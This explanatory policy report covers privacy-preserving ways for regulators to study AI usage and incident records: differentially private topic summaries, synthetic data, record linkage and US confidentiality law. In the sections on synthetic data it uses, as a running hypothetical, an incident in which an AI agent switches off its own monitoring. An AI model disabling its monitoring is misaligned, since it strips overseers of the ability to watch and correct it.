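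*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) removes the step that caused much of Urania's loss, the noisy choice of group centres. A model writes a summary and five keywords for each conversation. The system counts each keyword across conversations, adds noise to the counts, and releases only the keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A model then proposes topics based on those keywords and assigns each conversation to one. The system can repeat the process within each topic to find subtopics.

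Cohen and colleagues tested CALLIOPE with epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10 on six public datasets, which included bank customers' questions and film reviews but no chatbot logs. A model could match CALLIOPE's descriptions to the right documents more easily than Urania's, especially with strong privacy protection. Side-by-side comparisons, some made by people, also favoured CALLIOPE. It costs more to run, about $175 for a dataset of a million short requests, compared with $40 for Urania.

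A smaller epsilon gives CALLIOPE broader topics, because rare keywords no longer pass the threshold. If the system spent its whole budget on one list of keywords, a keyword would typically have to appear in around ten conversations at an epsilon of 10, dozens at 1, and hundreds at 0.1. A dangerous fault that affected three conversations would not show up at any of these settings. If no keyword passes, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list may look sensible, so a regulator could mistake it for a finding about the data. The regulator should also ask for the keywords that passed and the noisy size of each topic.

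Urania and CALLIOPE both apply their guarantee to single conversations, not to all of a person's conversations together. Another Google design, described in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, can protect the person across conversations. A model runs inside a secure enclave and answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as its topic or whether the user is frustrated. The system releases only totals with noise added. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference give an epsilon of 1 per user for the step that finds which labels to count.

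### What a government should require

Publishing summaries is riskier than receiving them in confidence, because publication lets an attacker who has planted conversations see the results. For publication, a government should ask for counts in fixed categories, with noise added to protect each user. Fixed categories leave no free text that could reveal an illness or a password. The developer should state the total privacy loss (epsilon) for everything it publishes about the same people, not only for each monthly table.

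Free-text descriptions are still worth having because they can reveal uses that nobody thought to list. A regulator could receive them in confidence, or researchers could study them in a research data center, even if the system that wrote them relies on filters. The government should first require a test in which independent auditors add artificial targets to a copy of the system and try to expose them with planted conversations. The copy should use the same models and settings as the real system and contain as few conversations as the smallest planned study. The auditors should report every target they exposed, because an average can hide a few serious leaks, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes a model.

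Two rules would make it harder to plant conversations. The developer could draw its sample from a period that ended before anyone proposed the study, so a dishonest researcher would be too late to add any, though the results would be somewhat older. For business users, each group should also include a minimum number of separate companies, because a thousand accounts may all belong to one bank.

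## Whether synthetic data can stand in for real records

Counts and summaries cover only what somebody thought to measure, so many researchers would prefer individual records that they can explore themselves. Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer generates from a statistical model of the real ones. If they were accurate and safe enough, a regulator could post them on its website, and anyone could study them without a background check.

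### How statisticians make a synthetic file

Suppose 1,000 hospitals have reported their region, their number of beds and their hours of AI use. A statistician could build a synthetic version in three steps:

1. Fit a model to the real table. The model describes how many hospitals each region has, how beds vary by region, how hours depend on both, and how far individual hospitals stray from the pattern.
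2. Draw a region for an artificial hospital, then a number of beds typical of that region, then hours typical of both.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, release the artificial rows and keep the real ones confidential.

The model can be a set of regression formulas, a decision tree or a neural network. The simplest kind draws each column separately, so it gets the number of hospitals in each region about right but usually loses the link between beds and hours. Every model keeps some patterns and drops others, so a file made for one purpose can mislead someone who uses it for another. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) assumes that people usually generate synthetic data for specific tasks.

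In a fully synthetic file, every value comes from the model, while in a partly synthetic file the statistician replaces only some columns, such as the hours, and keeps the real regions and bed counts. The partly synthetic file is more accurate, but *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) notes that the remaining real values might identify someone. If only one hospital in a region has 2,000 beds, people there can tell which row belongs to it.

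Full synthesis does not guarantee privacy either, because the model that generates the artificial rows is fitted to real hospitals' data, even though no row belongs to a real hospital. If one hospital used ten times as many hours as any other, a flexible model could generate an artificial hospital with similarly extreme hours, and people in the industry might recognise the original.

### Attacks on unusual records

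*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) measured this risk with hospital records from Texas and a standard table of census records. The attacker knows a person's record and wants to learn whether it was in the confidential file, which could reveal that the person had been a patient. The attacker collects similar data and generates many synthetic files from it, adding the person's record to the source data for some files and leaving it out for others. The attacker then trains a program to tell the two kinds of file apart and runs it on the file the agency released.

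Stadler and colleagues scored each person's protection from 0, where the person is as exposed as if the agency had published the real file, to 1, where the attacker learns nothing. People chosen at random scored close to 1. They also picked five unusual patients, such as some with very high bills. Under one attack, four of the five averaged below 0.8, and one scored below 0.005 when a neural network generated the synthetic file. Which people were exposed depended on the model and the attack, so an agency could not have predicted who they would be.

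Even with differential privacy, two of the five patients scored below 0.1. Epsilon was set to 0.1, which is very strong protection, and everyone should have scored at least 0.89. The software added noise to its model as intended, but it took the list of possible categories and the highest and lowest values straight from the confidential data, so a patient with a rare category or a record bill still left a trace. After Stadler and colleagues corrected the software, most of the patients got the protection that the theory predicted, but accuracy fell significantly. Incident data could leak in the same way. If "agent disabled its own monitoring" appeared as a category only because one developer had reported such a case, the list of categories alone would reveal the case.

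Newer evidence from the Census Bureau is more encouraging. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani selected households that an intruder could identify in the unprotected survey records. They made synthetic files from the records with and without those households, and checked how many of the households resembled at least one synthetic record. Including the households changed that share by at most 1.1 percentage points within a state and 2.5 points within a smaller area, so an apparent match is weak evidence that a household was in the original data. But these figures are averages over many households, and Stadler and colleagues found their worst leaks by testing one unusual person at a time.

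### The Census Bureau's two files

The Census Bureau has offered synthetic records to outside researchers for more than 15 years. One of its files, the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, imitates a confidential census of American workplaces and contains 21 million records for 1976 to 2000. *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata* explains that most countries' statistical agencies release no records on individual workplaces because the risk to confidentiality is too great. In 2014 the Bureau described work on a second generation of the database, but on its *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* page it still calls the product experimental and offers no data after 2000.

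The other file, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, covers about 783,000 people. It imitates answers to the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a survey of household finances that the Bureau had linked to tax and benefit records. Statisticians modelled the columns one after another with regressions and drew four synthetic copies, so that researchers could see how much the results varied from copy to copy. Early versions of the file were partly synthetic, but the current one, from 2018, is fully synthetic.

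Two Census Bureau economists, Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, ran the same analyses on this file and on the confidential records. For simple statistics such as averages and medians, the typical error was 8%. For regressions, which estimate how one thing depends on others, it was 24%, or 12% without one study of disability insurance that went badly. They also compared what a researcher would have concluded from 94 regression estimates:

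| Result with the synthetic file | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as with the real records | 63% |
| Missed a relationship that the real records showed | 33% |
| Found a relationship that the real records did not show | 2% |
| Found the opposite relationship | 2% |

An economist might welcome the low rate of false findings, but a safety regulator would worry more about the third of estimates in which a real relationship disappeared.

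Regressions on changes in a person's earnings over time were less reliable, because the synthesis model mostly described earnings levels. When researchers added outside data after the synthesis, the synthetic and real results had almost nothing in common, because the model did not include the relationship between the new data and the old.

Stanley and Totty regard these figures as a minimum because newer methods can do better. Freiman and colleagues used decision trees to create their test file, and conclusions drawn from it matched those from the confidential records 90% of the time. The Bureau's existing public sample, which contains real but blurred records, matched 94% of the time but lacked the detail to produce almost 300 of the roughly 1,700 regression results. The two tests measured different things, so better methods may explain only part of the improvement from 63% to 90%.

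Few researchers have trusted synthetic results enough to publish them. Cornell University's server for working with both Census files had about 300 registered users by the time it closed in 2022. Vilhuber (2024), in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, reports that almost none of the published articles used the synthetic results. Accuracy varied widely even within the business file. The margins of error around the synthetic and real estimates overlapped by 87% on average in one project, but by only 10% in another request.

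Researchers mostly used the synthetic files to write and test their programs. Census staff then ran the programs on the real records and checked the output before releasing it, a process the Bureau calls validation. Some users started this way while they waited for permission to enter a research data center. Validation took less than ten weeks at first, but it slowed considerably when the Bureau introduced new privacy rules. Programs often crashed on the Bureau's computers, and staff had to fix them by hand or send them back. Vilhuber proposes that researchers submit containers, which package a program with all the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine.

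The household file was still available in July 2025. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page advises users not to publish anything before validation, which can take as little as seven business days for simple results from clean code. For the business file, the Bureau warns of large delays. A successor to either file also faces a legal obstacle, because the Commerce Department's ban on adding noise to data covers synthetic data in most published products.

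### Validation servers for tax data

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to develop a validation server, which automates the work that Census staff did by hand. Outsiders need better tax data. According to USAFacts' *Improving the Timeliness, Accessibility, and Usefulness of Tax Data* (2026), the newest public file of individual tax returns covers 2015, so when Congress extended the 2017 tax cuts last year, most outside economists had no individual records showing the cuts' effects.

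Mendonca, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*, describe how a researcher would use the server:

1. The researcher writes a program in R, a statistical language, and tests it on a synthetic tax file.
2. The server runs the program on the confidential returns and adds noise to the results. The researcher never sees the returns.
3. The researcher sees how much accuracy each result would gain from a larger share of a limited privacy budget, and spends from a "Review & Refine" budget to improve the analysis.
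4. The researcher spends from a second budget to release the final figures for publication.

No official has to read each result, so many more people could use the data. But Burman (2024) notes that, because of the noise, the parts of a total may no longer add up to it, and that a researcher who tried many analyses in search of a striking result would quickly use up the privacy budget. Error messages can also reveal information. If a program fails because it tried to average an empty group, the researcher learns that nobody in the confidential file fits that group's description. The server also bases its noise on how much one record could change the result in data like those at hand, instead of on the worst case that full differential privacy assumes. This makes the results more accurate but weakens the privacy guarantee.

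The Urban Institute finished a working prototype in early 2024, using public data in place of the tax returns. The IRS has since had little capacity to develop it further. Its statistics division postponed its 2025 call for outside research proposals, and Johnson writes in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration* that staff cuts left too few employees to oversee even the projects it had approved. The NSF's application portal lists an IRS project to pilot a validation server on a tax credit for retirement savings. So far, though, the evidence for the method comes from a prototype that has not handled confidential returns.

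A statistical agency could run such a server on AI usage records from the 1,000 hospitals. A researcher could then get an answer in hours or days instead of spending months on clearance. The server would not help with a question about the five developers, because the noise needed to hide any one of them would still make the answer too inaccurate to use.

### Synthetic conversations

Chat logs are harder to imitate than tables because a single sentence can contain a name, an illness and an employer. Researchers have developed several ways to generate artificial texts with differential privacy:

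- **Private fine-tuning.** A language model trains on the real texts, while the training software limits each text's influence and adds noise. The model then writes new ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this the method that produces the best data, given enough private text and computing power.
- **Private prediction.** The system divides the real texts into separate batches. A model proposes the next word from each batch, and the system combines the proposals with noise, so that no single text decides the outcome.
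- **Private evolution.** A model that has never seen the real texts writes candidates. The system counts, with noise, which candidates lie closest to real texts, keeps the most popular, and asks the model for variations on them.

All three favour what many texts have in common. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) found that existing private-prediction methods cannot preserve a dataset's distinctive features, which a system needs to answer precise questions about it.

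A design from September 2026 goes further by deliberately avoiding unusual texts. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that differential privacy does not stop a system from producing something very close to one person's rare text. It requires only that the system be about as likely to produce that output without the person's text as with it. Like Anthropic Insights, their system turns texts into lists of numbers and groups similar ones. It publishes only a noisy average of the numbers for each common group, and a model turns the averages back into text. On four test datasets, the results were about as useful as those of the best existing method, which needs one trusted organisation to hold all the texts. In the new design, the texts stay on users' own devices, and users communicate with two servers at most twice.

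Bao and colleagues count a text as infrequent if fewer than a chosen number of texts have a similar meaning, and their system has only a small probability of producing output close to such a text. If a regulator set that number at 20, a dangerous fault that three people had described would almost never appear in the synthetic conversations. This would protect the people who reported the fault well, but the regulator would not learn about it. The guarantee also assumes that each person contributes one text, while a regular chatbot user might contribute hundreds.

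Synthetic conversations could still help researchers test their questions before running them on real records. Anthropic's research partners tested theirs on WildChat, which differed enough from Claude's traffic to mislead them. A private synthetic sample of Claude conversations might have exposed some of the badly worded questions earlier.

### Copying or losing a rare incident

The invented industry had 15 incidents: six at A, five at B, three at C and one at D. Suppose D's incident was the only one in which an agent switched off its own monitoring. A regulator wants to publish a synthetic file of 15 incidents that lists the developer and the cause of each.

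If the model draws the two columns separately, each artificial row has a 1 in 15 chance of naming D and the same chance of showing the monitoring failure. Both appear together in an average of only 1 row in 225, so about 6% of files would contain D's incident. When a monitoring failure appears, it is attributed to A 40% of the time, because A had 40% of the incidents.

A better model learns that the monitoring failure happened at D, so 64% of files contain D's incident. Each copy discloses a real event. The count is also unreliable. The incident is missing from 36% of files and appears at least twice in 26%, where D's calculated rate would be at least double the true 0.25 per million hours. Drawing thousands of rows would correct the proportions, but the file would then almost certainly disclose the incident.

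Differential privacy can hide the copy by adding noise to the counts, but the noise also creates false incidents. Suppose the regulator also records severity, so that there are 100 possible combinations of developer, cause and severity, and the real incidents fall into 12 of them. With an epsilon of 1, noise would create at least one false incident in about 27 of the 88 empty combinations. The regulator could remove nearly all of these by dropping any combination with a noisy count below 4, but D's incident would then remain in the data only about one time in 40.

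| Model | Files that contain D's incident | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Draws each column separately | 6% | Blames the wrong developers |
| Learns which values go together | 64% | Discloses a real incident |
| Adds noise and drops small counts | 2.5% | Loses the incident |

More computing power would not remove this conflict, because the model has only one example to learn from. People using the synthetic file can find out about that example only if the model learns it, and a model that has learned it can reveal the real record.

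### Where synthetic records would help a regulator

Before a reporting law takes effect, a regulator could send the same 20 made-up incidents to every developer and ask each to fill in the form. If two developers counted the same fault differently, the regulator could correct the instructions before any real reports arrived. Officials could also practise on artificial reports, including reports of emergencies that have never happened. Staff can write these records by hand without using confidential data, so the records can't leak any.

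Researchers could write and test their programs on synthetic usage records while they wait for access to the real ones. *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (2025) makes the same case for business surveys, which have few public files of individual records. A practice file needs the right columns and plausible values, but the results computed from it don't have to be correct. Vilhuber argues that if validation against the real data is fast, the quality of the synthetic data can be lower. A developer could therefore accept less accuracy in a practice file in exchange for strong privacy protection.

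A regulator needs real reports to count rare harms or discover new kinds, because a safe synthetic file will usually omit those cases. It also needs real records for enforcement, since a synthetic record is not evidence of what a company did. To check E's suspiciously low usage against its computing, the regulator would have to match E's real records with the cloud provider's, which contain no accounts for synthetic developers.

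## Whether usage, incident and compute records can be linked safely

Matching E's records with its cloud provider's is an example of record linkage, which means joining records from different sources about the same person, company, model or event. Analysts can use the joined file to answer questions that they couldn't answer from either source alone. The file also contains more detail about each person or company, which makes re-identification easier.

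### What a join can show

In the invented industry, A had the most incidents, but C had 0.30 incidents per million hours of use, three times A's rate. Calculating these rates requires only one total per developer from each source. Linking more detailed records could explain why C's rate is higher. Suppose the industry is health care, and the agents work either on hospital wards or in billing offices.

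| | Ward hours (millions) | Ward incidents | Ward rate | Office hours (millions) | Office incidents | Office rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 54 | 3 | 0.06 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On the wards, A's and C's agents have the same incident rate. C looks worse overall because its agents spend 60% of their hours there, compared with 10% for A's. A regulator that ordered C to make its agents as safe as A's would be addressing the wrong problem. To find this out, it would have to link each incident to the organisation where it happened, and then to that organisation's hours of use.

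### Which identifiers exist

An analyst can join two files only if both identify the same thing in the same way. Six kinds of information matter most for AI monitoring:

| What must match | Shared identifier today | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes: tax numbers, stock tickers, legal entity identifiers | One group may report through several legal entities |
| Model version | No | Developers and cloud hosts write names differently |
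| Deployer | Partly | Usage logs list accounts, not companies |
| Industry | Yes, but several systems | North American and European codes do not line up exactly |
| Time | Yes | A date may refer to the event, its discovery or the bill |
| Incident | No | Several reports may describe one event |

Records about the same model are harder to link when companies write its name differently. Anthropic, Amazon and Google have each used a slightly different name format for the same version of Claude. A national registry like the one McKernon and colleagues propose could give each version one number. For agents, Stein and colleagues suggest an identifier that the agent would display, so that a company dealing with it could tell which developer was accountable.

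Incident reports contain fewer details that could be used to link them. The four items that California and New York require do not include a model version or a shared incident number. If a hospital, its software supplier and a developer all reported the same failure, an official would have to work out from the descriptions that it was one event. Computer security had this problem until 1999, when the non-profit MITRE began giving each publicly known software flaw a number, called a CVE. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked better information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to make AI more secure. The paper also calls for common terminology.

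Identifying deployers takes work even inside a developer. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied which American public companies had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's records list accounts, while the financial database lists stock tickers, so they built a table linking the two, partly with a language model. They matched 534 tickers to usage but had to drop 117. The database had no suitable financial year for 50 of these, and the companies behind the other 67 first used the product after their last available year ended.

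The study found that adopters had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other companies. But it counted every unmatched company as a non-adopter, so any adopter it failed to match is in the wrong group. These errors would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### How companies got a common number

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, regulators and its trading partners struggled to work out who was owed what. Lehman had traded through many subsidiaries, and different databases listed them under different names. In 2010 the US Treasury called for a single system for identifying the companies in financial contracts. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, took up the idea in 2011 and endorsed a plan in 2012. The resulting legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that anyone can look up for free. A foundation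 set up in 2014 oversees the organisations that issue the codes.

Companies adopted the legal entity identifier (LEI) mainly because regulators required it. In 2012, US rules began to require an identifier in reports of certain derivatives trades. From 2018, EU rules barred investment firms from trading for a client company that was eligible for an LEI but did not have one. More than two million entities now have an LEI.

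States could use the same method for AI by refusing to accept an incident report without the developer's LEI and a registered model number. The LEI would easily cover frontier developers and large banks, but it would be less help with a small clinic that has never traded securities and so has had no reason to get one.

### Protected keys

Where no common number exists, a trusted agency can create one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Record Linkage and the Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* describes how the Bureau does this for people. The Bureau compares each incoming record with reference files built from federal records, using details such as name, address and date of birth. If it finds a good enough match, it gives the record a protected identification key. The same person gets the same key in every file, so researchers can join the files after the Bureau has removed the names.

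The matching relies on probability. Suppose an agency wants to know which of 1,000 hospitals an incident report describes. If names agree in 95% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, agreement on the name multiplies the odds of a match by 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, so a hospital with the right name has only about a 9% chance of being the right one. If postcodes agree in 90% of true pairs and 0.1% of false ones, agreement on the postcode multiplies the odds by a further 900 and raises the chance to about 99%. This assumes that agreement on the name and agreement on the postcode are independent.

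Some records never get a key. Raze, Perales and Landivar (2026) examined two large Census surveys from 2005 to 2022 and found that the share of people with a key varied widely between social groups, which can bias any study of the linked data. A regulator would have the same problem if small clinics were harder to match than large hospitals. If the two had equal incident rates, but the matching missed 10% of incidents at hospitals and 40% at clinics, the clinics would appear to have a third fewer incidents per hour of use.

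### Scrambled identifiers

Companies can also join their files without giving an agency any names. Each company runs its customers' names through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same fixed-length string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The companies then match their records by comparing the strings.

A single different character produces a completely different string, so everyone must first write names in the same way. Advertisers who match customers by email address remove spaces and capital letters before hashing, as PPC Land explains. Company names vary more than that. Suppose a regulator tries to link C's three incidents to C's customer list:

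| Incident report | Customer list | Same hospital? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield Hospital | Northfield Hospital | Yes | Correct match |
| St Anne's Hospital | Saint Anne's Hospital | Yes | Missed match |
| Mercy Hospital (in Ohio) | Mercy Hospital (in Texas) | No | False match |

The regulator would link two incidents, one of them incorrectly. A missed match makes St Anne's look safer than it is, and the false match attributes a failure in Ohio to a hospital in Texas. Most changes to a matching rule reduce one kind of error but increase the other. For example, adding the state to the text before hashing would prevent the false match, but any report that left out the state would then go unmatched.

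Hashing also hides names less well than it seems to. Anyone with a public list of hospitals could hash every name on it and look for matches in the records. With only five developers, checking all their names would take five attempts. Companies can prevent this by adding a secret key to the text before hashing it, but someone then has to hold the key.

America's DataHub Consortium (2025) reports on a pilot in which two federal statistical agencies, one for science and engineering and the other for health, used the contractor HealthVerity to link data about people. The records were linked through encrypted tokens made from personal details, and analysts received the joined data in a secure environment, without the tokens. However, HealthVerity also assigns each person a persistent identifier so that it can link further datasets consistently. Removing the tokens protects people from the analysts,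 but their privacy still depends on HealthVerity keeping its index of identifiers secure.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is the kind of method that Google and Mastercard used to find the records they had in common while keeping the rest secret. Suppose the regulator has a list of hospitals where an AI agent harmed patients, and wants to know which of them are C's customers. One version works like this:

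1. Both sides turn each hospital's name into a number by the same public rule. Northfield becomes 3.
2. The regulator raises 3 to a secret power, 5, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 13. C raises 13 to its own secret power, 7, takes the remainder again and returns 9.
3. C does the same with its customer list. It raises Northfield's 3 to the power of 7 and sends the remainder, 2. The regulator raises 2 to the power of 5 and also gets 9.
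4. The regulator finds 9 on both lists and learns that Northfield is C's customer.

The two powers can be applied in either order, so the same hospital always ends up with the same number. Neither party knows the other's power, so the regulator cannot recognise C's other customers and C cannot recognise the hospitals the regulator asked about. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to try every power.

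The method does not correct for differences in spelling, so St Anne's would still go unmatched. A dishonest participant can also learn too much by adding names to its list. If the regulator entered every hospital in the country, it would obtain C's entire customer list without breaking any encryption. C would notice the length of the regulator's list, so the two sides should agree on a limit beforehand.

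To calculate a rate, the regulator also needs the matched hospitals' hours. Some versions of the method return only the total of those hours, and secure multi-party computation can do the same.

### A clean room with 130,000 ChatGPT users

A data clean room matches two parties' records inside a controlled system and releases only totals. The Markup (2023) found no single standard for clean rooms, although a trade body's guide described limits on the kinds of query, the level of detail and how long users keep access. A regulator would therefore need to examine each clean room's rules.

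*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) matched about 130,000 people on consumer plans to employment records to learn how use varied with their jobs and education. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. The researchers could not see any individual's details, and they reported no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

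More educated people used ChatGPT more for work, which accounted for 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with graduate study. The share was 57% for people in computing jobs and 40% for those in non-professional jobs. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* notes that 52% of managers' work messages concerned writing.

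OpenAI could not have produced these figures from ChatGPT conversations alone, and the clean room let it produce them without giving researchers anyone's employment history. But the match covered only about one in 5,400 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in July 2025. People whose jobs appear in such records may also use AI differently from other users.

The rules excluded several questions that a regulator would ask. The researchers could not report on an employer with 60 users, or open the records behind a surprising result to check whether the match was wrong. The employment records did not show whether people's pay changed after they started using ChatGPT, and the matched data contained no information about harm. Economists in Denmark answered the pay question by linking a survey of chatbot use to official earnings records through June 2024, and ruled out average effects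 larger than 1%. Their study relied on government records covering the same people for years.

### Why each added source increases the risk

In the 1990s, Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees to researchers after removing the names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the record of the governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

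Sweeney later estimated how many Americans could be singled out in this way. Date of birth, sex and county were enough to single out 18% of the population. Replacing the county with the town raised this to 53%, and using the postcode raised it to 87%. The computer scientist Philippe Golle repeated the postcode calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

Companies are easier to single out because there are fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are spread evenly across ten regions, five size bands and five AI developers. Knowing a hospital's region narrows the candidates to 100, adding its size band narrows them to 20, and adding its developer narrows them to four. If a linked file also shows the month in which each hospital began using agents, the month will distinguish a given hospital from the other three about three times in four. Each of these facts might look harmless in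 its own file. Even a job title can reveal an employer, so Chatterji and colleagues withheld any title that appeared in only one organisation's workspace.

Linking records can also carry information from one part of someone's life into another. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) linked the job roles that people had entered for ChatGPT Business, a workplace product, to more than 800,000 work-related messages from the same people's individual accounts. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the sender's. Nobody read the messages, and OpenAI published only totals. But an employer or investigator who made the same link could see what a named employee had asked outside the company's own system.

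### Permanent files and temporary joins

After linking the records, a regulator can keep the joined file or delete it once the question is answered. A permanent file lets analysts follow a company over several years, correct false matches, and add incidents that come to light months after the use that caused them. It also lets a thief obtain all three kinds of record in a single theft. And because every record already has a key, officials can easily add new sources, including ones that nobody had in mind when the companies agreed to report.

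A temporary join leaves much less to steal or reuse, but the published answers remain, and readers can still subtract one from another to work out figures that were withheld. Each new question also requires matching the records again, which introduces new errors. If C disputes a result, nobody can check it unless the original records still exist. Developers often delete conversations within weeks, so a regulator that deleted its joined file in March might be unable to repeat the analysis in June.

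Some agencies split the work of linking records between organisations, so they can maintain a permanent link without keeping a permanent joined file. Wales's SAIL Databank, which holds health records for research, has one organisation match the names while another receives the medical details without them. A regulator could do the same with deployers, with one body keeping the table of company names and keys and another holding the usage and incident records. The first body could issue new keys for each study so that researchers could not join files from different studies.

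The regulator should keep a linked file of developers' totals by model, industry and quarter, because the file would contain no information about individual people and the regulator already knows who the developers are. For deployers, it could keep the linking keys and link the records only when it has a question. It should link conversations or employment records for one question at a time, release only totals for large groups, and set the deletion date before linking begins. That date should fall after the period in which a company can challenge the result.

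## Whether the law can keep the data confidential

A regulator that holds developers' totals and deployers' linking keys will have to promise to keep them confidential. How well that promise protects the data depends on who in government may see a record, who outside government can demand it, what officials may use it for, and what happens if it leaks. Congress and the courts developed most of the American rules in disputes over pesticides, grocery stores and hedge funds, but the rules would apply to AI companies too.

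### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, covers almost anything sensitive that a federal agency learns about a business. NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* reprints the Act, whose list of protected information includes trade secrets, processes, "style of work" and the amount or source of a company's income. A federal employee who reveals such information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. Developer E's compute records would easily fall within the list.

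However, the Act punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", so Congress can permit a disclosure in another statute, and an agency can permit one by regulation if Congress has given it that power. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act itself, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its records. The Act covers federal employees, so it would not apply to the California officials who receive incident reports.

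### Freedom of information and the Argus Leader ruling

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential", but the Act does not define "confidential". From 1974, courts mainly asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

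The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country had received in food-stamp payments over five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. A trial court found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group did. In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the trade group (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). It held that information is confidential if its owner actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, so a company no longer has to prove competitive harm.

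The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to look for one anyway. The assurance can be explicit, as in a regulation or website notice, or implied by a long history of protecting similar records. If the agency tells companies in advance that it will publish the information, the exemption does not apply.

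Suppose a reporter asked a federal agency for the five developers' hours of use. The agency could probably withhold A's figure if A had always kept it private, even if it was several years old. Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency must also foresee some harm from releasing it, but courts have disagreed about what this requires for business information. If B had already announced its hours to investors, B could not call them confidential. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to publish less. An agency that intends to publish a figure should say so on the form that collects it.

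### When disclosure is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court decided when this applies to secrets that a company has submitted to a regulator. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it needed to register its pesticides. It sued after Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to disclose much of this data and to use it in assessing competitors' products.

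The Court held that trade secrets can be property, since their value lies in keeping others from using them. Whether disclosure would take that property depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
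| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency would not disclose data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could disclose most health and safety data | No |

The Trade Secrets Act did not help Monsanto with its earliest data, because the Court said the Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality". Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

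If Congress promised AI developers confidentiality and later changed its mind, it could publish their old reports but might have to pay for any trade secrets in them. Developers would have no such claim over reports they filed after the change. A rule that provides for publication from the start is also easier to defend, but a court could still strike it down. The court in *Monsanto* assumed that companies submit data voluntarily in return for permission to sell a product. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. A developer could make a similar argument about its training methods, but would find it harder to show that a count of incidents was a trade secret.

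### The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, which has its own confidentiality clause. That clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects any information that the president considers confidential or that a company asks to keep so. An official who wilfully discloses it faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

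But the president can lift the protection by deciding that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The clause does not require the president to notify the company or ask a court. The Act also covers much more than weapons. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries.

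From 1953 the section also contained a stricter rule for the records of a price-control agency. The Justice Department was the only other federal agency that could see those records, unless the president decided that national defence required wider access. Congress removed that rule in 1992. The remaining clause does not mention other agencies, so a developer cannot tell from it how widely the developer's reports might circulate within the government.

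### Reports in California and New York

Both states' AI laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, also exempts whistleblowers' reports and developers' summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. California must limit access to those summaries to staff "with a specific need to know", but the law sets no such limit for incident reports.

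California's emergency office or attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law sets no rules for how recipients use a report and does not require them to keep it secret. A federal agency would answer requests for a report under federal law, and Exemption 4 would probably protect any business secrets in it.

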